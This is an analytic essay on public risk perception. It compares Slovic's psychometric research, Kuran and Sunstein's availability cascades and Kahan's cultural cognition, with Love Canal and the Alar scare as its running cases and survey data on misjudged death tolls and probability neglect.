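Many of the nine ratings overlapped. People who thought that a risk was voluntary, for instance, usually thought that it was well understood and controllable too. Factor analysis is a statistical method for replacing overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores. With two factors, the method treats each rating as a weighted sum:

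rating ≈ (weight A × score on factor A) + (weight B × score on factor B)

Ratings and factor scores are measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the scale for "uncontrollable" has weights of 0.8 on factor A and 0.2 on factor B, and a hazard scores 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B. Its predicted rating is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, so people should see it as much harder to control than most hazards. A computer finds the weights and scores that best explain the ratings, then adjusts the factors so that each scale depends mainly on one of them. The researchers name each factor based on which scales go together. Two factors were enough to represent all nine scales, and they looked the same in every group.

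Slovic's team repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 175 participants rating 90 hazards, from hair dyes and bicycles to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics, according to Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), who reanalysed the data. One factor, dread, grouped risks that people saw as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable, involuntary, unfairly distributed and dangerous to future generations. The other grouped risks that people saw as new, invisible, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science or by those exposed. Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' ratings in the 1979 study were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

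Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League's and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. But these are group averages for thirty items, which are much less noisy than individual opinions. The correlations also don't show which way the influence runs. People may think nuclear power is risky because they dread it, or they may dread it because they think it will kill them.

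### What a small accident can signal

In a 1987 *Science* article, Slovic argued that people also treat accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond the families involved, because people understand trains, but a minor nuclear reactor accident may cause an enormous reaction if people take it as a sign that worse is coming. His main example was Three Mile Island, an accident that killed nobody outright but led to stricter regulation and heavy costs for the whole industry.

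This can be good reasoning. Suppose the builders of a new kind of plant expect one serious accident in every 10,000 years of operation, while their critics expect one in every 100. At first you think the builders are nine times as likely to be right. Then a serious accident happens within the plants' first 100 combined years of operation. The chance of that was about 1 per cent if the builders were right and 63 per cent if the critics were. You should now think the critics are about seven times as likely to be right, even if the accident hurt nobody. One more train crash would barely change your estimate of the danger of trains, because their safety record is already long.

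Someone who reasons like this is learning about the odds from a revealing event, not making a mistake or expressing a value. People who lived nowhere near Love Canal plausibly learned from it in this way. Kuran and Sunstein set out to explain why calls to prevent "more Love Canals" persisted for so long, and one answer is that Americans learned from the overflow that buried waste in general might not stay buried.

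The inference depends on a representative sample, though. The news covers dumps that leak and ignores sound ones, so people who learn about dumps from television will overestimate how many leak. This is the availability heuristic again, and an observer will find it hard to tell whether someone has read a signal correctly or been misled by the coverage.

### Trust

How people interpret an accident depends partly on whether they believe those in charge. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk are a side effect of the American form of participatory democracy rather than a product of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust make these conflicts worse.

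In a survey that Slovic archived in 1998 as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, people rated how much each of forty-five hypothetical news events about a nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news generally changed trust more than good news did. Control reassured people, since one of the few pieces of good news with a strong effect was that a local advisory board had legal power to shut the plant down.

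Slovic suggested several reasons for this asymmetry. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as a leak or a lie, while good news is often another year without an incident. People also tend to find bad news more credible. Once they distrust an agency, they discount what it tells them, which makes the distrust hard to correct.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which drew on two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, confirmed that the type of news matters but found that people's existing trust matters too. A trusted agency may therefore keep the public's trust despite some bad news, while an agency that people already distrust will struggle to win them back with good news.

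### Love Canal and Alar in this light

Slovic used both cases mainly to illustrate stigma. In work with Robin Gregory and James Flynn in the 1990s, he cited Love Canal as a stigmatized place and apples during the Alar scare as a stigmatized product. People shunned both after heavy publicity. The comparison below goes further than he did by applying his general findings to the facts of each case.

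| Quality | Love Canal | Alar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Families had not chosen to live with chemical waste | Shoppers could not tell which apples growers had sprayed |
| Children | A school and playground stood on the canal | Small children eat a lot of apple products for their size |
| Visibility | Much of the waste was underground or in basement air | Nobody could see or taste the residue |
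| Who gained | The company that dumped the waste | The growers and the manufacturer |
| Cost of avoiding it | Leaving a house that might be impossible to sell | Buying different fruit |

Both cases have most of the qualities that go with high perceived risk, but they differ in how much control people had. A frightened parent could deal with Alar in a minute by pouring the juice down the sink, while a family at Love Canal needed the government to buy its house. Much of the campaigning there aimed to get this control, and the two relocations gave it to the residents.

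Trust explains some of what happened at Love Canal better than dread does. According to Kuran and Sunstein, officials probably held back from reassuring residents at first partly because they feared that reassurance would only breed distrust. In September 1978, weeks after scientists had begun to play down the danger, state health commissioner Whalen published a report called *Love Canal: Public Health Time Bomb*, which described a "modern day disaster". Governor Carey set up an expert panel in early 1980. The panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its conclusions made no appreciable difference.

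Kuran and Sunstein find the panel's verdict remarkable because of the political climate. Slovic's work on trust makes the public's indifference to the verdict less surprising. The state had told residents that their homes were dangerous and then sent mixed messages for eighteen months, so they had little reason to believe another official group that found nothing wrong. In the 1998 reissue of her book, Lois Gibbs told readers that "government will protect you from such poisoning only when you force it to", and urged them to talk with their neighbours instead of relying on official reassurance.

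That advice also shows how distrust can help a cascade spread. People who won't believe the health department have less information to go on, so they rely more on each other, and informational cascades spread under those conditions. If this happened at Love Canal, officials helped cause the cascade by losing people's trust.

Whalen's plan to move only pregnant women and children under two drew two kinds of objection. The residents it left behind complained that it was unfair. That complaint would have been reasonable however small the risk was, and a count of expected deaths leaves it out. Gibbs inferred that everyone else was in danger too. Her objection was weaker, since a dose that harms a fetus may be harmless to an adult, and better information might have answered it.

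Parents had good reason to doubt EPA's reassurances about Alar in 1989, since the agency had once proposed banning it. Kuran and Sunstein also speculate in a footnote that the scare drew some of its intensity from the story of Adam and Eve. If they are right, people were responding partly to what the apple meant to them rather than to the odds of cancer.

This kind of explanation is too easy, however, because there are so many qualities to choose from that almost any scare will have several. Comparing hazards that people fear with hazards they ignore is more informative, and Sunstein opens his review of Slovic with such a comparison. In the late 1980s, the EPA compared the public's health concerns with its own experts' rankings. Four of the public's top five concerns were radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts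 rated as high. The public was least concerned about indoor air pollution and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, and the experts rated both as high.

The pattern fits Slovic's theory well, because industry imposes the feared risks on other people, while radon enters people's homes from the ground. It fits the availability heuristic almost as well, because television news seldom covers radon in homes.

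### The same qualities in Kuran and Sunstein

Kuran and Sunstein knew this research and accepted much of it. Their article lists fifteen traits that make a risk more or less acceptable, including whether it is voluntary, puts children at special risk, has reversible effects or involves institutions people trust. They write that most people want meaningful and morally satisfying lives, and are not officials trying to maximize years of life saved.

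Their table of traits contains some slips. It shows an evenly distributed risk as worse than an unevenly distributed one, but they surely meant the reverse, since the text beside it says that people pay special attention to risks that are "inequitably distributed". The row on benefits also looks reversed, since it makes a risk less acceptable when its benefits are clear. They treat immediate harm as worse than delayed harm, whereas *Rating the Risks* counts delay among nuclear power's undesirable qualities.

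Heavy media coverage is also on the list, which is odd because, unlike unfair distribution, it reflects only how much people hear about a hazard and not the hazard itself. If coverage alone makes a risk less acceptable, campaigners can make any risk less acceptable by publicising it.

Kuran and Sunstein's main reservation about the research is that in the typical laboratory study, researchers keep people from talking to each other, so the results can't show where the judgments come from. Outside the laboratory, people learn from one another whether a risk is controllable, and the same danger can seem controllable in one decade and uncontrollable in the next. If public discussion treats all pollution as a loss from some imagined state of purity, people will feel any pollution as a loss. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that the availability heuristic is the dominant influence on these judgments.

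They are right that a person's feeling of dread or helplessness may come from a cascade. If someone rates Love Canal as catastrophic after a week of alarming broadcasts, the rating partly reflects the broadcasts. But the argument works better for some traits than for others. The school on top of the canal and the cut-off at age two were facts that publicity brought to people's attention, and people who then objected to them were not making an availability error.

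### Is lay judgment a rival rationality?

Slovic drew a stronger conclusion from his findings than Kuran and Sunstein did. He held that lay people have a rival rationality, meaning that they judge risk by a defensible standard that differs from the experts' standard. Sunstein challenged this view in a review of Slovic's collected papers. He circulated the review as a draft in 2001 and published it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2002.

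Sunstein describes the dispute as one between technocrats, who want government to follow the evidence, and populists, who want it to follow the citizens. He quotes Senator Joseph Biden as an example of the populist side. At a Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, Biden said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactions did but still feared a reactor more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their cultural values.

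Sunstein admires Slovic's research and thinks it mostly supports the technocrats. Slovic himself had shown that people misjudge how many deaths different causes produce. In one study he told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year, about 50,000 at the time, and asked them to estimate deaths from forty other causes. They guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism and homicide and too low for stroke, asthma and diabetes. People also tended to think accidents kill more people than disease, when the reverse is true.

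Slovic's work on what he called "intuitive toxicology" gave Sunstein more evidence. Slovic and his colleagues asked toxicologists and lay people whether they agreed with statements such as "There is no safe level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent". They also described a farming town where several malformed children had been born, and asked whether pesticides were very likely the cause. Lay people were more inclined than toxicologists to accept such claims. A parent who believes that any exposure to a carcinogen will probably lead to cancer is bound to dread a sprayed apple, and will report that dread on a rating scale. The dread comes from a mistake about doses, though it looks like a value.

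Slovic's later research strengthens this objection. He and his colleagues found that people often judge risks and benefits from a single overall feeling, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. When told that a technology had large benefits, many people also concluded that its risks were lower, although they had heard nothing new about the risks. If dread and perceived risk both come from one bad feeling, they will correlate almost perfectly on a questionnaire without either explaining the other.

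Still, a mistake about deaths cannot account for everything in Slovic's data. The League members and students expected very few people to die from nuclear power in an average year, and still ranked it first. They may well have been wrong about how bad a disaster could be, but they were clearly not ranking risks by the number of deaths alone. Experiments that ask people to choose between programmes with known death tolls come closer to separating the two explanations.

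Sunstein also doubts that qualities like dread are clear enough to guide policy. Someone who says they dread cancer may mean that it is painful, that it kills slowly, that it is common or merely that the word is frightening. Government might reasonably spend more to prevent a painful death than a quick one, but a frightening word is a poor reason to spend more. Voluntariness is just as unclear. Sunstein and Kuran had already noted that no sharp line separates voluntary from involuntary risks. Nobody has to fly, for example, yet many people regard a plane crash as an involuntary risk and a car crash as a voluntary one.

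This is a good reason to ask more precise questions, but it doesn't show that the qualities are empty. "Did you choose this risk?" can become "Did you know about it?" and "What would you have had to give up to avoid it?" Most families at Love Canal did not know, and leaving would have meant losing their homes. Parents did not know about Alar either, but once they did, they could avoid it by buying other fruit. These answers support public help for the Love Canal families much more strongly than they support emergency action over apples.

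Howard Margolis, a public policy scholar on whom Sunstein relies, explains disagreements between experts and lay people with less appeal to values. *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* describes the prevailing view, associated with Slovic, as holding that ordinary people have a much richer sense of what is at stake than experts do. Margolis thought this view missed a simpler explanation. People who notice only the danger want to be safe whatever the cost, and people who notice only the cost of precautions want to get on with life. Experts are more likely to notice both the danger and the cost.

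Sunstein's best example is asbestos in New York City's schools. In 1993 parents demanded its removal, but after the work had kept the schools closed for weeks, many wanted them reopened. The risk was no more voluntary or less dreadful than before. The parents had only begun to notice the burden of removing the asbestos. This explanation fits the Alar scare, where the growers bore most of the cost, but fits Love Canal less well, because residents there were asking to give up their homes and neighbourhood and could see what they would lose.

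Slovic has answers to some of this. His 1987 article allowed that lay people sometimes lack information, and claimed only that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. He also argued that the experts' own measures contain value judgments. Suppose that one programme would save fifty people aged seventy-five, with about ten years left each, and another would save ten small children with about seventy years left each. The first would save more lives, but the second would save more years of life, about 700 against 500. An official cannot decide which measure to use by collecting more data. Kuran and Sunstein use both in the same paragraph, when they suggest that the money spent on waste sites could have saved more "life-years" elsewhere and then list annual deaths from smoking and poor diet.

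Experts' judgments about the facts are not neutral either. The study of intuitive toxicology found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. In the Alar dispute, the manufacturer's toxicologists and the environmental group's analysts each reached the conclusion that suited their side. But expert bias doesn't do much to support the public's judgments, because the remedy might be better experts.

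By 2010 Slovic was giving human error a larger place. *The Psychology of risk* still stresses the importance of trust, but it also discusses research on "risk as feelings" and ends by asking when people's responses to risk are rational and when they are not. Slovic treats feelings as necessary for making decisions but also as a source of error, for instance when people feel no more about thousands of deaths than about one. Someone who holds this view can defend lay people's concern for fairness without defending every fear they report.

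Sunstein had also shifted his position somewhat. In 2006, replying to a critique by Slovic, Dan Kahan and others, he accepted that it can be rational to care whether a risk is fairly distributed and whether it could be catastrophic. He and Kuran had said much the same in 1999, but his review had given such concerns far less weight. The potential for catastrophe matters little here, because neither Love Canal nor Alar threatened to kill thousands of people at once. Fairness matters a good deal, especially at Love Canal, where the families had gained nothing from the dumping and the state first offered to move only some of those it had frightened.

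## Do public priorities come from misjudged odds or from values?

A person who wants government to spend heavily on a rare danger may believe that it kills a lot of people, or may know that it kills few and want the money spent anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using ratings of dread. They have to measure what people believe about the odds and what they want done, and see how closely the two are connected.

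### Guessing what kills people

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the odds comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was. The students picked the right cause 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent.

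Some of the errors were large. Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents, but only about one person in five chose it as the more common cause of death. The students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about twenty times as many.

Sunstein's evidence against Slovic comes from the same project. It is an experiment that told people the death toll from motor accidents and asked them to estimate the tolls from other causes. The table shows the average guesses of the 39 people in that group. The last column compares each guess with the group's typical guess for causes about as common.

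| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average guess | Guess relative to equally common causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 times |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 times |

People guessed too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones. Their guess for homicide was less than half the true figure, and it counts as an overestimate only because they guessed even lower for similarly common causes. The famous finding that people exaggerate vivid deaths and overlook quiet ones is about these relative errors, shown in the last column.

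The local newspaper had a similar slant. Over 184 days it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, though suicides were more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that such coverage partly caused the errors. They warned a new group that publicity and memorable cases could mislead them, but this group did no better than people who had not been warned.

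*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 US data alongside later estimates from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland to test the long-standing textbook claim that the news distorts people's sense of what kills them. The media covered dramatic deaths disproportionately in all three countries, but only the Americans' estimates were skewed towards such deaths. The combined data favoured the view that people's estimates have no such bias, by between five and seven to one depending on how Pachur measured drama. The number of cases people knew of in their own social circles predicted their estimates in every country.

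People who judge a risk by counting cases among their acquaintances are still using the availability heuristic, as in Kuran and Sunstein's example about AIDS, and this fits what happened at Love Canal. But Pachur's result weakens the link between heavy news coverage and mistaken estimates, and the Alar story depends on that link.

I would be cautious about generalizing from this, because the European samples are small and comparing rankings can miss large errors in the numbers themselves. Strokes and car crashes are also familiar, so most people can count cases among their acquaintances. Parents in 1989 could not judge Alar's risk that way, and may have relied on television for lack of anything else.

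### Paying to be rid of a risk

Probability neglect needs a different kind of test, because someone can know the odds and still ignore them. Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one version of the question. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the question either just mentioned cancer or called it "very gruesome and intensely painful". *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reported a repeat of the experiment at Harvard. The table gives the average amount, with the median, or middle answer, in brackets.

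| Students | Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago | Plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) |
| Chicago | Vivid | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard | Plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard | Vivid | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) |

Sunstein and Zeckhauser later claimed that payments to remove the vividly described risk "did not vary", but at Chicago this is true only of the median. The average payment rose by 81 per cent, compared with 173 per cent for the plain description, and the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were nearly the same, $108 and $123. The Harvard results fit the claim much better, though one Harvard group had only thirteen students.

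Even when the question left out the gruesome details, the Chicago students would pay less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk. Sunstein also cites a study in which people offered about the same insurance premium whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in ten million. Most people seem to have little feel for numbers this small, whether or not they are upset. The design of the arsenic survey may also have narrowed the gap between the students' answers. A student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk should pay about $1,000 to remove the larger one, but the highest answer available was "$800 or more".

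A defender of lay values can explain only part of this result. It is reasonable to pay more to avoid a gruesome death than an easy one, because it is worse, but that doesn't explain why the odds should matter less. If a gruesome death is twice as bad, people should pay twice as much to avoid it at both levels of risk, so the ratio between their payments at the two levels should stay the same.

The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a much larger effect with electric shocks. They asked people to imagine taking part in an experiment with some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless shock. According to Sunstein, the median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, the payments were $7 at 1 per cent and $10 at 99 per cent. Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked people how much money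 they would want in return for accepting a shock, and the amount did not vary between a 1 per cent chance and a certainty.

It's hard to see what value could explain this, since nobody is treating anyone unfairly. The best reply is that people are paying to avoid the wait. Sunstein describes experiments in which people counted down to a possible shock, and their bodies reacted to how strong it would be but not to how likely it was. If a small chance is nearly as unpleasant to wait for as a large one, paying $7 to escape the wait is not foolish. Sunstein accepts that worry is a real loss. But people facing a 99 per cent chance would almost certainly suffer the shock as well as the wait, and they offered only $3 more. At least some of them were probably ignoring the odds.

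Another experiment that Sunstein cites is closer to Love Canal. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon. People responded the same way to a nuclear-waste risk of one in 100,000 as to a risk of one in a million. When the waste and the radon were equally dangerous, people were much more inclined to act against the waste. This gap was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparing the danger with normal risk levels narrowed the gap, but it remained large.

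Sunstein treats this experiment as more evidence of probability neglect. People's stronger wish to act against the waste could also reflect a judgment about responsibility, because somebody produced it. But they also reported that the waste was a greater threat, and blame doesn't make the same dose more dangerous. Their responses seem to reflect both a value and a mistake about the risk.

### A hundred risks compared

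Most of these experiments cover one or two hazards, often chosen because they are frightening. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman, 2019) covered 100 risks, including every one that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. Friedman showed 3,000 American adults random pairs of these risks. Depending on the question, they said which risk killed more Americans, which caused more harm, which was more unfair to its victims, which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, or which it should spend more money on. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

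Respondents ranked the risks by deaths fairly well. The correlation between their ranking and the true one was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, and they got 72 per cent of the comparisons right. The students in 1978 scored almost exactly the same, though they judged different pairs, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Lichtenstein and colleagues called their participants' accuracy "quite poor", whereas Friedman calls the public well informed. Both descriptions are fair, because people know roughly which dangers kill more but are often badly wrong about how many more.

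Whether people knew the order of the risks had little to do with what they wanted government to do. Perceived harm alone accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in spending priorities, while judgments of fairness and responsibility accounted for 83 per cent. In a model that included all of these, a risk chosen as the more unfair in ten percentage points more of its comparisons was chosen as the higher priority in about four points more. The same increase for harm went with an increase of about one point in priority. The pattern held for Republicans and Democrats, and for people with and without college degrees.

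Terrorism ranked third in priority but 51st in perceived deaths, near bicycle accidents, so people's wish to spend money on it didn't come from a belief that it killed many Americans. They ranked it second both for unfairness to its victims and for the government's duty to prevent it.

The supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* has results for hazards like those at Love Canal and in the Alar scare. Respondents ranked chemical spills 77th for deaths, below the true rank of 68th, but 25th in priority. They ranked pesticides 60th for deaths, above the true rank of joint 81st, but only 57th in priority. Respondents gave these answers decades after the two scares, so the results can't show what people believed at the time. But they do show that people can want action on chemical hazards without thinking that those hazards kill many people.

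Friedman's results are strong evidence against the idea that misjudged death tolls explain the public's priorities in general. They are weaker evidence against probability neglect. Friedman groups probability neglect with the biases that distort people's estimates, but someone who knows that terrorism kills few Americans and still ranks it third is behaving as Sunstein would predict.

In Friedman's main analysis, people's ratings of worry and of how bad a disastrous year could be made no clear difference to their priorities once the other judgments were included. Both ratings should have predicted priorities well if people were simply focusing on the worst case. The disaster rating did matter somewhat in a more detailed analysis of individual answers.

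The figure of 83 per cent also needs some care, because asking which risk government has more responsibility to reduce is close to asking which risk it should spend more on, so the answers were bound to be related. Friedman replies that people distinguish the two, since they ranked nuclear war first for responsibility but 21st for spending. The survey is also correlational, so it cannot rule out that some people call a danger unfair because it already frightens them. Friedman allows that respondents may use such judgments to justify policies they support for other reasons.

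An earlier survey, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, conflicts with Friedman. It compared 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis with 150 non-experts. People's desire for action depended largely on how worried they were, and their worry depended largely on how likely they thought the harm was. The experts gave lower probabilities than the non-experts. One possible reason for the conflict is that the survey covered personal precautions as well as government action. People deciding how to protect themselves have more reason to think about their own odds than about fairness.

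Both surveys also compare risks at a single moment, whereas an availability cascade is a change over time. Sunstein cites a finding by George Loewenstein and Jane Mather that public concern usually tracks the actual level of risk, except in occasional "panics". The usual pattern is evidence against the view that the public is permanently misinformed. The panics are better evidence for Kuran and Sunstein, because neither the danger nor people's basic values are likely to change much in a few weeks. But people's knowledge can change that quickly, and a sudden rise in concern after a discovery need not be a mistake. The waste at Love Canal had been there for more than twenty years before its neighbours learned much about it.

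### Telling error from value in a town's water supply

Contaminated drinking water is a good hazard for trying to separate the two explanations. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Americans ranked it fifth for priority but only 61st for deaths, close to its true rank of 69th. They also ranked it fourth for unfairness and third for government responsibility. These rankings suggest that its priority reflects values, but respondents also ranked it second for the harm it could do in a disastrous year, ahead of nuclear war, which is very hard to defend as a judgment of fact.

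Suppose an old dump is leaking arsenic into the water of a town of 50,000 people, and the lifetime cancer risk is one in 100,000. The expected toll is half a case of cancer. Most residents want the government to pay for an expensive filter. Researchers could change one detail of this scenario at a time and measure how that support changes.

| What the researchers do | What they find | What it suggests |
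| --- | --- | --- |
| Give residents the estimate from a source they trust | Residents lower their own estimates, and support falls | They had misjudged the odds |
| Tell another group that the risk is 1 in 1,000, or 50 cases | Support is no higher in this group | Neglect of probability, or a rule that polluters must always clean up |
| Keep the original risk but say that the arsenic is natural | Support falls, though residents think the water just as dangerous | A value about responsibility |
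| Offer a road scheme that would save ten lives for the same money | Residents still choose the filter | A value they hold even at a known cost |

The second result is ambiguous by itself, but the third helps to interpret it. Residents who are applying a rule about polluters should want the filter less when there is no polluter, while those who can't stop picturing cancer should want it just as much.

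Slovic and Sunstein could still disagree about the third result, because Sunstein and Zeckhauser list indignation at imposed risks among the causes of overreaction. An experiment can show that residents care more about arsenic from a dump than about arsenic from rock, but not how much extra the government should spend for that reason. The road scheme at least shows residents what else the money could do. If they drop the filter when they hear that the road scheme would save ten lives, they had probably not considered the alternative, as Margolis would expect.

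## What is cultural cognition, and how was it used against Sunstein?

Slovic's hazard ratings describe what people fear on average, but they don't explain why two Americans who watch the same news can disagree about whether a nuclear plant or a handgun is dangerous. Dan Kahan explains such disagreements by cultural cognition, people's tendency to form factual beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldviews (their preferences about how society should be ordered). Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues used this idea to argue that much of what Sunstein called bad reasoning was a conflict of values. Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is itself a kind of bad reasoning.

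### From dirty shoes to global warming

In *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, Kahan and Braman (2005) trace the idea of cultural cognition to the anthropologist Mary Douglas's *Purity and Danger* (1966). Douglas wrote about societies whose members believed that adultery, incest and disloyalty caused epidemics and natural disasters, which gave everyone a practical reason to obey the moral code. She thought modern people do something similar. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but people call them dirty when they are on the dining table because they don't belong there.

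Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended the argument to modern hazards in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They held that people notice some dangers and disregard others in ways that support the kind of society they favour. Someone who resents the power of big business will readily believe that factories are poisoning a river, since that would justify regulating them. Someone who values free markets has a motive to doubt the claim. So does someone who respects established authority, because a warning of environmental catastrophe implies that the people in charge are incompetent.

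Wildavsky also wrote the sceptical book on environmental scares that gave Kuran and Sunstein much of their evidence about Love Canal and Alar. Their reliance on him is a little awkward, because he and Douglas had argued that disputes over environmental danger come from "an ongoing debate about the ideal society", which is close to the view that Kahan later used against Sunstein. Wildavsky's theory also implies that readers may find his scepticism convincing partly because it suits their politics.

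Douglas explained a group's beliefs about danger by their usefulness in maintaining its morals. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation, because a belief's usefulness to a group doesn't explain how any member comes to hold it. Kahan and Braman therefore looked for causes in individual psychology. People find it uncomfortable to believe that something they admire does harm. Their feelings about an activity, which depend on their culture, also affect how dangerous they think it is. Kahan and Braman think trust matters most. Hardly anyone can check for themselves whether contaminated groundwater causes leukaemia, so people rely on those they trust, who usually share their values and already lean the same way.

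Discussion within a group then strengthens whatever view the group started with. For this point, Kahan and Braman cite Kuran's work on preference falsification and Sunstein's work on group polarization. Their theory therefore includes something much like Kuran and Sunstein's informational and reputational cascades, except that these cascades occur within a cultural group.

### Measuring a worldview

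Douglas had classified worldviews on two dimensions. Kahan and his colleagues turned these into survey scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian, which they called "solidarist" at the time. These are some of the statements that they put to people, in paraphrase:

| Scale | Statement | Agreement suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical to egalitarian | The country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | Hierarchical |
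| Hierarchical to egalitarian | Society would be better off if wealth were more equal | Egalitarian |
| Hierarchical to egalitarian | Parents should encourage boys to be more sensitive | Egalitarian |
| Individualist to communitarian | Government interferes far too much in everyday life | Individualist |
| Individualist to communitarian | Society should make sure everyone's basic needs are met | Communitarian |

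The researchers combine each person's answers into a position on each scale. The scales are separate, so someone who believes in both traditional family roles and generous public support would be a hierarchical communitarian. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan says this way of measuring worldviews is one of the things that distinguish cultural cognition from other attempts to test Douglas and Wildavsky's theory. Douglas advised on the research, and Kahan and his colleagues thank her in their acknowledgements for counsel that was supportive but "often painfully direct".

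### Three people and a handgun

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) used cultural cognition to criticize Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in their review, *Fear of Democracy*. The review, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006, contrasts three models of how people judge risk. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose that keeping a gun at home gives a family a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stopping a serious attack and a 2 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, and that the two outcomes matter equally.

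A rational weigher compares the two chances and gets rid of the gun. Some economists assume that people behave roughly this way, at least on average and over time. An irrational weigher who has just seen a burglary on the news puts the chance of stopping an attack at 10 in 10,000 and keeps the gun. Kahan and colleagues say Sunstein sees the public as irrational weighers. Sunstein rejects the label with some reason, since he and Kuran had insisted that it is not irrational to follow other people when one knows little.

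A cultural evaluator asks what owning a gun means. People who see it as a sign of self-reliance and courage will tend to keep the gun, while people who see it as a sign of patriarchy and distrust of strangers will want the law to restrict it.

This third model covers two different kinds of people, and much of the dispute depends on which kind Kahan means. One gun owner accepts the accident figures but keeps the gun because depending on the police would be humiliating. Another keeps it because they believe the accident figure is wrong, given the sort of people who publish such figures. No statistic contradicts the first owner's value, but the second owner is mistaken about the odds, and the values behind that mistake don't reduce the danger.

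Kahan describes both people who support a policy more for its meaning than its effects and people whose values shape their beliefs about its effects. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a blog post about the review, Kahan (2005) wrote that egalitarians want stricter gun laws less because they think the laws would make society safer than because they find the meaning of guns abhorrent. Yet Kahan and Braman say that worldviews determine "what citizens believe about the empirical consequences" of a policy, and that people who hold these beliefs are sincere.

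There is some evidence for the first kind. Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) cites a survey in which 87 per cent of people who opposed more gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. But most of them probably never believed that it would reduce crime, so it was easy for them to agree. A better test would be whether people who do expect a law to save lives still oppose it.

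### Which examples come to mind

The availability heuristic doesn't explain why people notice and remember some examples of a danger rather than others, and Kahan and colleagues thought culture could. Kahan gives the example of a school shooting. Egalitarians and communitarians focus on the dead children and conclude that guns are more dangerous than they had thought. Hierarchical and individualist people focus on the teachers, whom the law barred from bringing their own guns, and conclude the same about gun control.

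This adds to Kuran and Sunstein's theory, which does not explain why the same vivid event should push people in opposite directions. But it doesn't replace the availability heuristic. Both groups in Kahan's example are changing their minds because of one memorable case, as the heuristic would lead them to do. Kahan says there is no reason to call either response biased, because each group is forming a view that expresses its values. That is too generous, because one shooting is very little evidence of how often guns kill children or how often an armed teacher would save them, and both groups may have changed their estimates far more than it justifies.

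### Status, and the experts

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, added a motive to this account. They drew on the sociologist Joseph Gusfield, who had argued that groups fight over some laws, such as those against alcohol, because the law shows whose way of life society respects. Kahan and colleagues thought disputes over risk work in a similar way, because calling an activity dangerous lowers the standing of the people who take pride in it. Those people will therefore resist the charge, and their rivals will welcome it.

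Kahan and colleagues used this idea to explain the "white male effect", the finding that white men in the United States fear many hazards less than women and minorities do. Earlier researchers had found that about a third of white men, who worried very little, accounted for the difference, and that these men tended to be individualist and to dislike egalitarian ideas. Kahan and colleagues suggested that such men dismiss the dangers of industry and guns because their status depends on both. In their own survey, sex and race affected people's fears only in combination with certain worldviews.

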